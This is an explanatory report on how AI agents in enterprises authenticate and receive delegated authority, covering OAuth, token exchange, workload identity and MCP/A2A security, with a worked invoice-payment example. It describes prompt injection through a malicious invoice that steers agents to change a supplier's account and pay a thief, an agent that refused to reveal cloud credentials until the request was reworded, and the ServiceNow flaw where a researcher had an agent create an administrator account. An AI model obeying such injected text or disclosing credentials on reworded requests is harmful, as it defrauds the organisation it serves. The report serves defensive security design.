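# Delegated authority and machine-to-machine trust in multi-agent enterprise systems

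## Agents, principals and credentials in an enterprise

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through tools until a task ends. A tool is anything outside the model that the software can call, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process paperwork. Most of this work involves systems that an employee or department has access to, and the agent uses part of that access. A program that receives a request from another program therefore has to establish which program sent it and how much of someone else's authority the sender has.

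*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's working cycle into steps. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and its authors work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. A user or another program gives the agent a request. The agent software then sends the model text, called the context, containing the request, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of any earlier actions. The model returns text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software calls the tool, adds the result to the context and sends it all back to the model. The cycle stops when the model's output, or a rule in the software, marks the task as finished.

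The model only produces text, and the surrounding program acts on that text. The program can therefore hold the passwords and keys without exposing them to the model.

In ordinary distributed software, programmers decide in advance which component calls which. An agent's sequence of calls is determined while it runs, and Zhou and Zhang (2026) show why this complicates permissions in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The assistant can process the records locally or pass them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second also discloses the records to another service. Permission for one route need not cover the other, and a user who stated only a goal may not have considered the difference.

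An agent's tools can include other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among sub-agents, which often have their own identities and credentials. Deloitte's *Path to agentic transformation* gives an example from a healthcare organisation, in which a patient asks for an urgent appointment and the cost of the visit. One agent looks for nearby clinics, another retrieves the insurance terms, and an orchestrator combines their answers into one reply.

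Arrangements of this kind are still fairly rare at scale. In a Deloitte survey of 501 leaders at US organisations between April and June 2026, 15% reported scaled, orchestrated use of several agents. Another 43% were expanding their agents across functions, and 42% were testing or had a few in use. The survey covered only organisations that were already at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies must be lower. Single agents have spread further. In McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above 1 billion dollars said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI, which is a reason to treat the numbers as rough.

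### The supplier-invoice workflow

Ana works in the finance department of a company that buys from many suppliers. She is allowed to read their invoices, edit the company's supplier records (which include bank account numbers) and approve payments of up to 10,000 euros. The limit applies to each payment, not to the day's total.

Ana now asks an orchestrator to pay the week's invoices, and the orchestrator passes the work to three sub-agents. The mail agent opens the messages and reports the supplier, the amount and the account number on each invoice. The records agent compares those details with the supplier's record and updates the record if something has changed. The payments agent approves the payment.

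| Agent | What it can touch | Contact with text from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The three sub-agents; it has no access of its own to the mailbox, the records or the payment system | Only what the mail agent passes on |
| Mail agent | The invoice mailbox: reads messages and attachments | Reads it directly |
| Records agent | Supplier records: reads and edits them, bank details included | None directly |
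| Payments agent | The payment system: approves payments of up to 10,000 euros each | None directly |

On paper, the permissions are carefully divided so that no agent both reads strangers' messages and moves money. The orchestrator holds none of Ana's three permissions directly, but it can request the use of any of them.

### Principals, tokens and the protocols between them

A principal is a party that can hold permissions and whose identity other systems can check. Ana and the payment system are principals, and so is each of the four agents if the company has given it an identity. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation decides what that principal may do. Even after authenticating Ana, the payment system should refuse her a payment of 12,000 euros, because she is not authorised to make it.

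Zhou and Zhang distinguish a principal's authority from a grant. Authority covers all the resources the principal may reach and the effects it may produce, and a grant gives part of that authority to an agent under stated conditions. Ana has authority over invoices, records and payments while she has the job. When she asks an agent to pay this week's invoices, she makes a rather vague grant.

Such grants are usually made through OAuth, a framework that lets an application obtain limited access to someone's resources without holding that person's password. Before OAuth, people gave applications their passwords, and *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the IETF's current draft of the framework, lists the problems this caused. Applications got far more access than they needed. Users could not revoke one application's access without changing the password,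 which cut off all the others, and a break-in at any application exposed everything the password protected.

OAuth places an authorisation server between the person and the application. This server authenticates the person, obtains approval and issues an access token, a short record that the application presents to a service to show what it may do. The token's scope is the set of operations and resources that it permits. If the mail agent's token only permits reading the invoice mailbox, the mail server should refuse a request to delete a message. The service that receives the token has to check its scope, so a narrow scope gives no protection if the service ignores it.

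OAuth is an authorisation protocol, although people usually encounter it when logging in. Hardt and colleagues state that it lacks the components needed to authenticate users. Another protocol, OpenID Connect, adds them. A valid token therefore shows that an authorisation server granted some access earlier, but not that Ana is at her desk or wants this particular payment.

Two newer protocols standardise how agents communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent connects to tools, data sources and services. Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how agents find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results across vendors and organisations. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an agent publishes a card stating what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send the agent tasks with no person in between. The Linux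 Foundation, in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A one year after its launch, though support can mean much less than daily use.

MCP bases its authorisation on OAuth, so a tool call involves more parties than the agent and the tool. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists a user, a host application, one or more clients, servers and authorisation servers, and the databases and other services behind the servers. Ana's orchestrator could reach its three sub-agents over A2A, and each sub-agent could reach its own system over MCP. The mailbox and the payment system may well use different authorisation servers. A single request from Ana would then depend on several separate trust decisions.

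### On whose behalf an agent acts

An agent can act for a user, for a system or for itself, according to Kasselman and colleagues. When Ana asks for the week's invoices, the payments agent acts for her. When a scheduled job starts the same workflow on Friday night, the agents act for a system. The records agent acts for itself if it searches for duplicate supplier entries under permissions that the company gave it directly. The same agent could act in all three ways in a day, so a service that receives only the agent's identity cannot determine whose limits to apply. Kasselman and colleagues therefore want the user or system to delegate authority to the agent, and want that party's identity to stay attached to the work for each authorisation decision and for the audit trail.

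Many companies do something looser. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association. It found that 36% of organisations gave an agent a dedicated identity, 43% ran agents on shared or generic accounts and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. The percentages overlap because one organisation can do all three, and they count organisations, not agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a lower figure, 21.9%, for organisations that treat agents as independent principals. If the payments agent runs under Ana's own login, the payment system's log doesn't distinguish her approvals from the agent's.

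Baron's summary gives 68% as the share of organisations unable to "clearly distinguish" agent activity from human activity, but the survey found that 68% could not do so *very* clearly. In the same survey, 69% agreed, most of them only somewhat, that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

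### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when an attacker steers its actions through injected text, stolen credentials or altered code. Its blast radius is everything the attacker can then read, change or trigger.

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent reads, so that the model treats it as an instruction. An attacker can do this without breaking into any system. For example, somebody emails Ana's company an invoice with small print instructing any software that processes it to replace the supplier's account number and pay at once. The mail agent opens the invoice because opening invoices is its job.

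A model cannot simply be told to obey Ana and ignore the invoice, because Ana's request, the developer's instructions and the text of the invoice all arrive in one sequence of tokens (the small pieces into which software cuts text). The model then continues that sequence. *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, a Computer Weekly article, quotes a team at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describing a model as "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far".

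Databases are open to a similar attack, SQL injection, which engineers largely know how to prevent. An attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries stop this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction. No equivalent exists for language models, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, lists ways of trying to impose that distinction: detecting injection attempts, training models to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, and marking for the model which text is data.

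These measures can make attacks fail more often, and models may well have become harder to fool in the year since. But an attacker can keep sending emails, so a defence that usually works is a weak basis for letting software edit bank details. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority gets to act on their behalf, which roughly describes the mail agent.

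An attacker with stolen credentials does not need to trick a model. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash dump and reuses it for a new transaction with a larger amount. They are more critical of static API keys, the fixed strings that many programs use as passwords, because these keys tend to last a long time and do not establish who is presenting them. Injected text can also lead to theft if the model can read the keys, so their draft forbids giving the model any access to credentials. In Baron's survey, 81% of respondents agreed that manipulated prompts could make an agent reveal credentials or tokens, though this figure measures concern rather than actual incidents.

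Altering the agent's code is the most thorough of these compromises. An attacker who changes the agent's program, or a component that it loads, controls the part that makes the calls, so the model's behaviour hardly matters. Credential issuers have some defence against this. Kasselman and colleagues describe systems that examine software before giving it a credential, for instance by checking whether its code is intact and where its components came from. An agent that has read a malicious invoice would pass such an examination because its code has not changed. Otsuka and colleagues likewise point out that attackers can inject instructions, steal credentials and abuse tool access without changing the underlying model.

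### A valid identity and the wrong payment

Suppose the malicious invoice asks for 9,800 euros and gives a new account number. The mail agent reports both, along with the instruction to update the supplier record. The orchestrator asks the records agent to change the account, then asks the payments agent to pay. The money goes to a thief even though every check succeeds. The mail agent may read the mailbox, the records agent may edit supplier records, the amount is under 10,000 euros, and the trail leads back to a real request from an employee.

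Ana authorised the payment of invoices that her company owed, but nothing in the credentials expresses that condition. Otsuka and colleagues point out that, for running software in general, a credential can prove that a trusted process is making a request but does not guarantee what the process will do next. Zhou and Zhang trace the problem to how text leads to action. A document may properly supply facts, such as the amount due, and influence what an agent does, but entering the agent's context does not give the document the right to approve anything. They also argue that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so the right to read an invoice does not imply the right to act on it.

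Limiting the agent's permissions to what Ana intended would help, if it were possible. Kasselman and colleagues call the task that an agent receives its mission and note that it usually comes in natural language. They expect a planning step to turn the mission into specific access requests before the agent asks for authorisation, but leave how that step should work outside the scope of their draft. In Ana's case, the step would have to turn "pay this week's invoices" into something narrower than "edit supplier records and approve payments". The obvious candidate for doing this is the same kind of model that has just read the thief's invoice.

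## How machines prove who they are, compared with people

The payment system in Ana's company may receive a request from Ana, who has logged in through a browser, or from the payments agent, which connects with no person present. Either way, the system must identify the sender before it can apply the 10,000-euro limit. People and programs prove their identity in different ways, and most of the methods for programs are older than AI agents.

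### How Ana logs in

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out how government systems should authenticate people, and many companies borrow from them (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). They describe authentication as establishing that someone controls the secrets used to claim an account. A successful login gives reasonable assurance that the visitor is the same person as last time, but it doesn't show who that person is. The company establishes that at enrolment, when it checks the person's identity, opens an account and registers one or more authenticators, such as a password, a phone app or a security key.

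Suppose Ana starts with a password. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the guidelines, sets a minimum of 15 characters for a password used alone and 8 for one used with another authenticator. Services should no longer require particular mixtures of characters or force a password change without evidence of a compromise. They should reject common or leaked passwords and normally allow no more than 100 failed attempts in a row. However long the password is, Ana sends the same string every time, so anyone who records it can reuse it. She can also type it into a fake site.

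A passkey avoids both problems. Ana's device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the service the public one. At each login the service sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature. The key pair is tied to the service's real domain name, so a lookalike site gets nothing it could use at the real one. NIST calls a method phishing-resistant only if it gives this protection without relying on the user to notice the fake.

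Temoshok and colleagues define three levels of assurance. Level one accepts a single factor. Level two requires two distinct factors, such as a password and a code from a phone, or a passkey that Ana unlocks with her fingerprint. Level three also requires a private key that software cannot copy out of its hardware, which excludes passkeys that sync between devices. A phone code counts as a second factor but does not resist phishing, because a fake site can pass the code to the real one within seconds. NIST has stopped accepting phone prompts that ask people to compare two codes and tap "approve", because attackers sent so many prompts that some people approved one to make them stop.

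After login, the service gives Ana's browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, so she doesn't have to log in again at every click. A thief who copies the cookie can usually take over the session, which is one reason to keep sessions short. At level two, Temoshok and colleagues recommend ending a session after 24 hours, or after one hour without activity. At level three, a session must end after 12 hours, and they recommend ending it after 15 minutes without activity.

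Before a sensitive action, such as changing a supplier's bank account, the system can require Ana to authenticate more strongly than she did to open her session. The guidelines call this step-up authentication. The system can also require her to press a button on a security key, so that malware on her laptop cannot use the key without her noticing.

Ana uses her passkey and security key to prove who she is when she is at the keyboard. NIST's *Session Management* tells services not to treat an access token as a sign that the user is present. If the payments agent acts on Thursday night using a token that Ana approved on Monday, her passkey and security key are not involved.

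### What a program presents instead

The simplest method is a static API key, which the program sends with each request. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an "antipattern" for agents, partly because they are hard to replace. A dozen programs may store the same key in their configuration files, and changing it can break any that someone forgets to update. A thief can use a stolen key from any computer to do everything it permits, until the company notices and replaces it.

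A client secret is a little safer than an API key. The program sends its identifier and secret to an authorisation server, which returns an access token that expires after, say, an hour. The program presents only the token to the payment system, so someone who breaks into the payment system gets only tokens that expire within an hour. But a thief who finds the secret in the program's configuration can request new tokens indefinitely, which is about as useful as having an API key.

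With a signed assertion, the program never sends its secret. It holds a private key and signs a short statement containing its identifier, the intended server and an expiry time. The authorisation server checks the signature with the matching public key and issues a token. A stolen statement works for a few minutes at one server, but a thief with the private key can sign any number of new ones.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an author at Anthropic, applies this method to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns, and it signs the assertions. A customer accepts the platform's signing key once instead of distributing a secret to each agent. This saves work, but anyone who steals the key for a customer could pose as any of that customer's agents.

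Mutual TLS checks identity as part of the connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server has to present a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and each side proves that it holds the private key belonging to its certificate. A thief who copies a certificate can't authenticate with it without that key. NIST also counts TLS with client certificates as phishing-resistant for people, and US government identity cards use it, so Ana's card and a server in a data centre could authenticate in much the same way.

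The weakness of authenticating machines through an encrypted connection is in the network between them. Kasselman and colleagues point out that proxies, gateways and load balancers often close the connection and open a new one. If a payments agent connects through a gateway, the payment system may authenticate the gateway but get no reliable information about the agent.

### Copied tokens and proof of possession

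API keys, client secrets and most access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief who finds the payments agent's token in a log file can immediately send payment requests.

Proof of possession stops a thief from using the copied token. The authorisation server ties the token to a public key, and the client must sign something new with the matching private key for each connection or request. The thief cannot produce that signature, so the payment system rejects the request.

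The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has drafted two ways of doing this that still work when a request passes through a gateway, because the proof travels with the message. In one, the agent attaches a small signed token, called a workload proof token, to its request. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the agent's identity token. The payment system checks the signature, confirms that it is the named recipient and can refuse any request whose number it has already received.

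The agent can instead sign parts of the web request, including a digest of its contents. If anything along the route changes a payment from 980 euros to 9,800, the signature no longer matches. Unless the designers include the host name in the signed parts, a request meant for a test system might also be accepted by the real one. Neither method ties the proof to a particular connection, so a captured message can work a second time if the recipient doesn't check its expiry time and unique number.

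An attacker who controls the agent's program can make it sign anything without copying the key. Keeping the key in protected hardware prevents copying but not this kind of use.

### Identity issued to running software

Each of these methods assumes that the program already has a key or secret, which somebody had to put there. Workload identity removes much of that manual step by giving a running piece of software an identity based on checks of where and how it runs. The most established version is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE identifier resembles a web address, with the name of a trust domain (the company, for instance) followed by a path that names the workload. WIMSE's drafts generalise the same model, and a SPIFFE identifier is one form of WIMSE identifier.

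When the payments agent starts on one of the company's servers, a provisioning component gathers evidence about it. Kasselman and colleagues mention checks on the code and its components, proof from the hardware, and information from the platform that launched the agent. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the agent receives a credential that links its identifier to a new cryptographic key. The agent has to renew the credential before it expires, and the component can repeat the checks. The draft leaves companies to decide whether to require several independent pieces of evidence when more is at stake.

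The evidence serves roughly the same purpose as Ana's enrolment. It also shifts trust to the provisioning component, because anyone who takes over that component could issue credentials for any program in the company.

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A thief who copies a one-hour credential at a random moment has, on average, half an hour to use it. With a static key that the company replaces once a year, the thief has six months on average, if nobody notices. But a program can do a lot of damage in half an hour. Ana's limit applies to each payment, so a program making one 9,900-euro payment a minute would move 297,000 euros before the credential expired. Expiry is more useful for ending an incident nobody has spotted than for keeping it small.

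A product that supports SPIFFE does not necessarily require proof of possession. SPIFFE defines three credential formats: a certificate for mutual TLS, an identity token that the agent uses with proofs of possession, and a signed token that is a short-lived bearer credential. If an older system accepts none of these, the agent has to trade its workload credential for one the system recognises, through a process called token exchange.

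The rules for applying this to agents are still a draft. By September 2026 the WIMSE working group had adopted the text by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version.

### People and machines compared

| | Ana | A program such as the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the check proves | She controls the authenticators on her account | With a static key, that the caller has a string. With a workload identity, that the caller controls a key issued to software that passed certain checks |
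| How the first credential arrives | The company checks her identity and registers a password or passkey | A person pastes a key into a configuration file, or an issuer examines the running software |
| Second factor | A phone code, security key or fingerprint | None in the usual sense. Several independent checks before issue come closest |
| Lifetime | Her account lasts as long as her job, a session for 12 to 24 hours at the higher levels | Static keys can last for years. Workload credentials expire and renew automatically |
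| Revocation | The company closes the account, but sessions at separate services may run on until they expire | The company replaces a static key everywhere, or stops renewing a workload credential and waits |
| Phishing | Fake sites can collect passwords and codes, but not a usable passkey signature | No fake login page is needed. A malicious endpoint can collect a bearer token and reuse it elsewhere |
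| Normal behaviour to compare against | Location, device and working hours | Ordinary services repeat the same calls. An agent's calls change with each task |
| Who answers for the act | Ana | The agent's owner, if the company has named one |

Giving a program a second password adds little security, since a thief who copies the configuration file gets both. Ana's second factor helps because it is in a different place from the first, on her phone or in her fingertip. A program can get nearly the same protection by keeping its key in separate hardware.

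Comparing current behaviour with normal behaviour is a less reliable check on agents than on people or ordinary software. For people, NIST suggests monitoring a session for signs of fraud and asking the person to authenticate again if something looks wrong. A payroll program that suddenly reads the customer database is easy to flag, but an agent may call an unfamiliar tool just because it received an unfamiliar request.

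### What an agent's identity leaves open

A workload identity shows which software is running, but not whose instructions it is following. After the mail agent reads the malicious invoice, it still passes every check, so its next credential renewal succeeds. A short credential lifetime helps against an outsider who has stolen a copy, but not against an attacker who steers the agent from inside, because the agent keeps renewing the credential. Proof of possession has the same limit, because the payments agent will sign the attacker's payment with its own key.

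People can be fooled too. A caller pretending to be the supplier might talk Ana into changing the account number, and her passkey would work normally while she did it. But the company can ask Ana to confirm the change, and she can look at the invoice again or phone the supplier on a number she already has. If the company asks the agent to confirm, it gets another answer from the same kind of model, with the same invoice in its context.

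The identity also doesn't show whose task the agent is doing, because the draft gives each agent exactly one WIMSE identifier, which stays the same whether the agent works for Ana, for a scheduled job or for itself.

#### Why the model must not hold credentials

Kasselman and colleagues prohibit giving the model credentials, whether the agent's own or those its tools need, because the model could use them directly, reveal them by accident, or disclose them if injected text told it to. If the surrounding program keeps the payment token and attaches it only when making the call, the model cannot reveal it, even if text in an invoice tells it to.

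Tools can expose credentials to the model without anyone noticing. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a tool that fetched log files containing API keys and another that returned a database address with a password inside. Wiz's researchers also tested an agent that could reach its cloud provider's internal service for temporary credentials. The agent refused a direct request for the credentials but returned them when the request described the same step as validating a role. Developers who want to keep credentials away from the model therefore have to filter what tools return as well as what they put in the prompt.

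Even if a company manages to keep the token away from the model, it has only prevented theft of the token. The model can still generate a payment request, and the program will attach the token to it.

### How MCP and A2A authenticate each end

An MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, can run on the same machine as the agent or elsewhere on the network. A local server usually takes its credentials from its environment, and neither it nor the agent logs in to the other. For remote servers, MCP.Directory's *OAuth 2.1 for Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes a flow that combines OAuth 2.1 with four other standards for finding servers, registering clients and specifying which server a token is for.

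In outline, the client contacts the MCP server without a token, and the server refuses the request and points to a document that names its authorisation server. The client looks up how to use that authorisation server and registers with it if necessary. The user logs in and approves the access. The client then requests a token for this particular MCP server and sends it with every later request. Because the token is issued for a named server, a token for the mailbox should fail at the payment system, provided the payment system checks which server the token is for. The client authenticates the MCP server through its TLS certificate, as a browser does with a website.

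A2A leaves more to the operator. Each agent publishes a card listing the authentication methods it accepts, which may be API keys, OAuth, OpenID Connect or mutual TLS. The calling agent obtains a suitable credential separately and sends it with the request. An operator can therefore follow the protocol and still rely on a static key. A caller that reads a forged card could send its task and token to an attacker, so A2A lets operators sign their cards. The signature helps only if callers check it, and it does not cover the messages that agents exchange.

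### What scans of MCP servers found

The first widely used version of MCP had no authentication mechanism. The March 2025 version added OAuth, but using it remains optional. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a scan by the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 servers on the public internet with no authorisation controls. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg describes an earlier scan by the security company Knostic that found 1,862 exposed servers. The researchers checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without authentication.

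The numbers are now much larger. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 on 6 May. Censys had begun scanning only on 24 April, so some of the increase probably comes from servers it had not yet found. Of the 12,520, 11,379 listed at least one tool to the anonymous scanner. About 90 offered tools with names such as "run_command", and nine appeared to process payments. Censys recorded the tools that servers advertised but did not call them, so it did not test what a stranger could do with them. At least one server, which displayed what looked like a company's production keys, was probably a decoy.

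Wiz went further and called some of the tools, leaving out those that could write or delete. It found MCP in 80% of the cloud environments in its data, and about one in six of those exposed at least one server, or roughly 13% of all the environments. Around 70% of the exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, about 42% returned real data, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system behind them. One server returned a named person's retirement-account balance without requiring a login. Wiz adds that anonymous access is sometimes deliberate, for example on a server that publishes weather forecasts and doesn't need a password.

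The two companies disagree about which protocol version most servers use. Censys found 89.4% on the March 2025 version, while Wiz reports that nearly all still negotiate the original November 2024 version. The scanners' own software may explain part of the difference, because a client proposes a version when it connects and the server answers with one it supports. The difference has limited importance because a server on a newer version can still run without authentication.

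Static secrets are more common where the server itself connects to a database or mailbox. Dumbris (2026), in *Only 8.5% of MCP Servers Use OAuth*, reports that of more than 5,200 catalogued servers, 88% need a credential to function, 53% rely on static API keys and 8.5% use OAuth. Dumbris is arguing for gateways as the remedy. The figures can't be combined with those from the scans because the catalogue isn't limited to servers on the open internet.

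A server that requires no login and also stores a key is much more dangerous than a server with only one of these flaws. Anyone can call it, and it will use its own credential to fetch the data. The database receives a valid key and a well-formed query. Wiz points out that this produces no failed logins and so no alert. The server is a confused deputy, but here the attacker doesn't need to trick a language model.

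Remote MCP servers that use OAuth can still be vulnerable. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes servers where an attacker could redirect the victim's authorisation code, a short-lived string that a client trades for tokens, to an address the attacker controlled. The attacker could then trade the code for tokens and use the tools as the victim. Vendors fixed the flaws in late September 2025, after reports in July and August, and the MCP specification gained guidance on the problem in November.

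### The ServiceNow flaw

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use for IT support and other internal requests. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider with no account could act as any user of a company's ServiceNow system if they knew that user's email address. Costello describes how this worked in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*.

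ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack through a web API. Each connection has a configuration record, called a provider, that governs two checks. First, the outside program authenticates with a fixed secret. ServiceNow then identifies the employee who is writing, which it can do by matching a detail in the message to an account, a feature called auto-linking. When ServiceNow added AI agents to Virtual Agent, it created new providers so that outside agents could send tasks to ServiceNow's agents.

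Those providers failed on both checks. ServiceNow had shipped them with the same secret in every customer's system, so anyone who learned it could connect to any company that had them active. They required only an email address to link an account, with no second factor. The chatbot then treated everything in the conversation as coming from the owner of that address. Requiring passkeys and single sign-on (one central login for all of a company's services) for every employee would not have stopped the attacker, who never reached a login page.

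Costello thought the impersonation alone had fairly limited consequences. An attacker could send a message to support staff in an administrator's name, but the replies went to an address set in advance, which the attacker could not read. AI agents made the impersonation far more serious because an outsider could use the same interface to start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even one that the company had not deployed to any chat channel. ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records in any table and had the same identifier in every installation. Costello, posing as an administrator, had it create a user and give that user the administrator role.

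The agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello could not see the question but knew roughly when it would come, and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. The confirmation step assumed that the person in the conversation was the administrator, but the linking had already misidentified that person. If the records agent in Ana's company asks "Ana" to approve a new bank account in a channel that accepts her email address as proof of identity, the answer is not evidence that Ana approved it. The request has to reach her through a channel that authenticates her separately.

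ServiceNow's entry in MITRE's vulnerability database, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), confirms that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do anything that user is allowed to do. It rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The evidence that an attacker could also create an administrator account comes from Costello's demonstration. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, a claim that is partly advertising. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

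AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. AppOmni warns that customers can recreate the problem with their own providers and agents. It recommends requiring a second factor when an outside account is linked to an internal one, which would have prevented the impersonation in this attack. Allowing only single sign-on would not have been enough, since an agent with administrator rights could be told to turn direct login back on. Costello also advises companies to switch off unused agents, because the interface would run any agent that was still active.

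## How a person or system hands authority to an agent

The payments agent can prove which software it is, but the right to approve payments of up to 10,000 euros belongs to Ana. The payment system therefore needs evidence of how much of that right Ana gave the agent. An agent can receive authority by impersonation or by delegation, and the choice affects what the company can later learn from its logs.

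### Impersonation and delegation

An agent impersonates a user when it acts with the user's credentials, or with a token that identifies only the user. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify both the agent and the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the IETF standard for trading one token for another, treats an impersonator as indistinguishable from the user within the rights that the token covers. Those rights can still be limited, for example by a token that expires in a minute or works only once.

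Suppose the payments agent approves the thief's invoice for 9,800 euros. Depending on the method, the payment system's log would contain one of these lines:

```
Impersonation  14:02:11  approve_payment  9800 EUR  user=ana
Delegation     14:02:11  approve_payment  9800 EUR  user=ana  actor=payments-agent
```

An investigator can't tell from the impersonation line whether Ana, her agent or somebody with her stolen session cookie made the payment. With the delegation line, the investigator can list everything the agent approved, for Ana or anyone else, and the company can block the agent while Ana keeps working. The payment system could also set a lower payment limit for agents, which is impossible if every request appears to come from Ana. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that agents' actions often can't be told apart from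 their users' and recommends delegation instead.

### OAuth flows for a user, a system and the agent itself

An OAuth flow is a sequence of messages that a program uses to get a token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the authorisation code flow when an agent acts for a user. The orchestrator sends Ana's browser to the authorisation server, where she logs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves the access. The server sends the browser back with a short-lived code. The orchestrator authenticates with its own credential to trade the code for a token. Because Ana and the agent log in separately, the agent never handles her passkey, and a stolen code is of little use to someone who cannot also authenticate as the agent.

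When the scheduled job starts the workflow on Friday night, no one is there to approve its access, so an administrator has to decide beforehand what the job may request. The job obtains its own token and presents it to the orchestrator, which acts here as the protected service. If the orchestrator then calls other services for the job, the orchestrator's token should identify the job as the party the orchestrator represents.

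An agent acting on its own behalf, such as the records agent looking for duplicate suppliers, can use the client credentials flow. It authenticates to the authorisation server and receives a token with no user involved. Microsoft requires an administrator to approve the permissions of agents that work this way. That approval matters more than Ana's because no individual's permissions limit what the token allows.

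### Token exchange and a token for Ana's orchestrator

The token from Ana's login may not work at the next service. To call the payments agent, the orchestrator needs a token made for that agent, and it can get one by token exchange. It sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents Ana, and an actor token, which represents the orchestrator. It also states where it wants to use the new token and what for. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. Ana's token can include a field listing who may act for her, which the server can consult. If everything is in order, the server returns a signed token with contents like these:

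```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-orchestrator" },
  "aud": "https://payments-agent.example.com",
  "scope": "payments:approve",
  "exp": 1796032800
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the server that issued the token. The other fields limit its use:

- `sub`, the subject, is Ana, whose authority the orchestrator is using.
- `act`, the actor, is the orchestrator. Chains of agents can nest one `act` field inside another.
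- `aud`, the audience, is the payments agent. Any other service should reject the token.
- `scope` permits approving payments, but not reading the mailbox or editing supplier records.
- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 30 November 2026.

If the orchestrator finishes at 9:20, the token remains valid for another 40 minutes after the task is done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorisation decay. The token also isn't limited to this week's invoices, and it contains no amount, supplier or account number.

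A company can adopt token exchange and still end up with impersonation. If the orchestrator sends only Ana's token, the authorisation server has no actor to record, and the new token identifies Ana alone. Even when the orchestrator also sends its own token, Jones and colleagues let the server decide whether to issue a token that identifies both. They also let each company decide whether the requesting program must authenticate. If authentication is not required, a thief who has copied Ana's token can exchange it for others.

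A broad request can include unneeded permissions that are easy to overlook. Suppose the orchestrator needs to read the mailbox and edit supplier records. If it asks for one token with both scopes at both services, the request covers all four combinations, including permission to edit the mailbox. Separate requests for each service avoid this.

Products differ in where they record the actor. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* documents an on-behalf-of flow that uses a different OAuth grant type from the token exchange standard, and Microsoft identifies the agent for audit logs in a field named `azp` or `appid`. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format. In that draft, `client_id` identifies the registered application, `sub` the principal who authorised the action, and `act.sub` the actor using the authority. One registered application may run several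 agents, so the application's identifier is not always enough to identify the agent.

### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to do only what falls inside three sets: what the user may do (U), what the agent may do (A) and what the task needs (T). Its effective authority is the intersection, U ∩ A ∩ T. For Ana's payments agent, the rule gives these results:

| Request from the payments agent | Within Ana's rights? | Within the agent's rights? | Needed for the task? | Result |
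|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 980 euros that the company owes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
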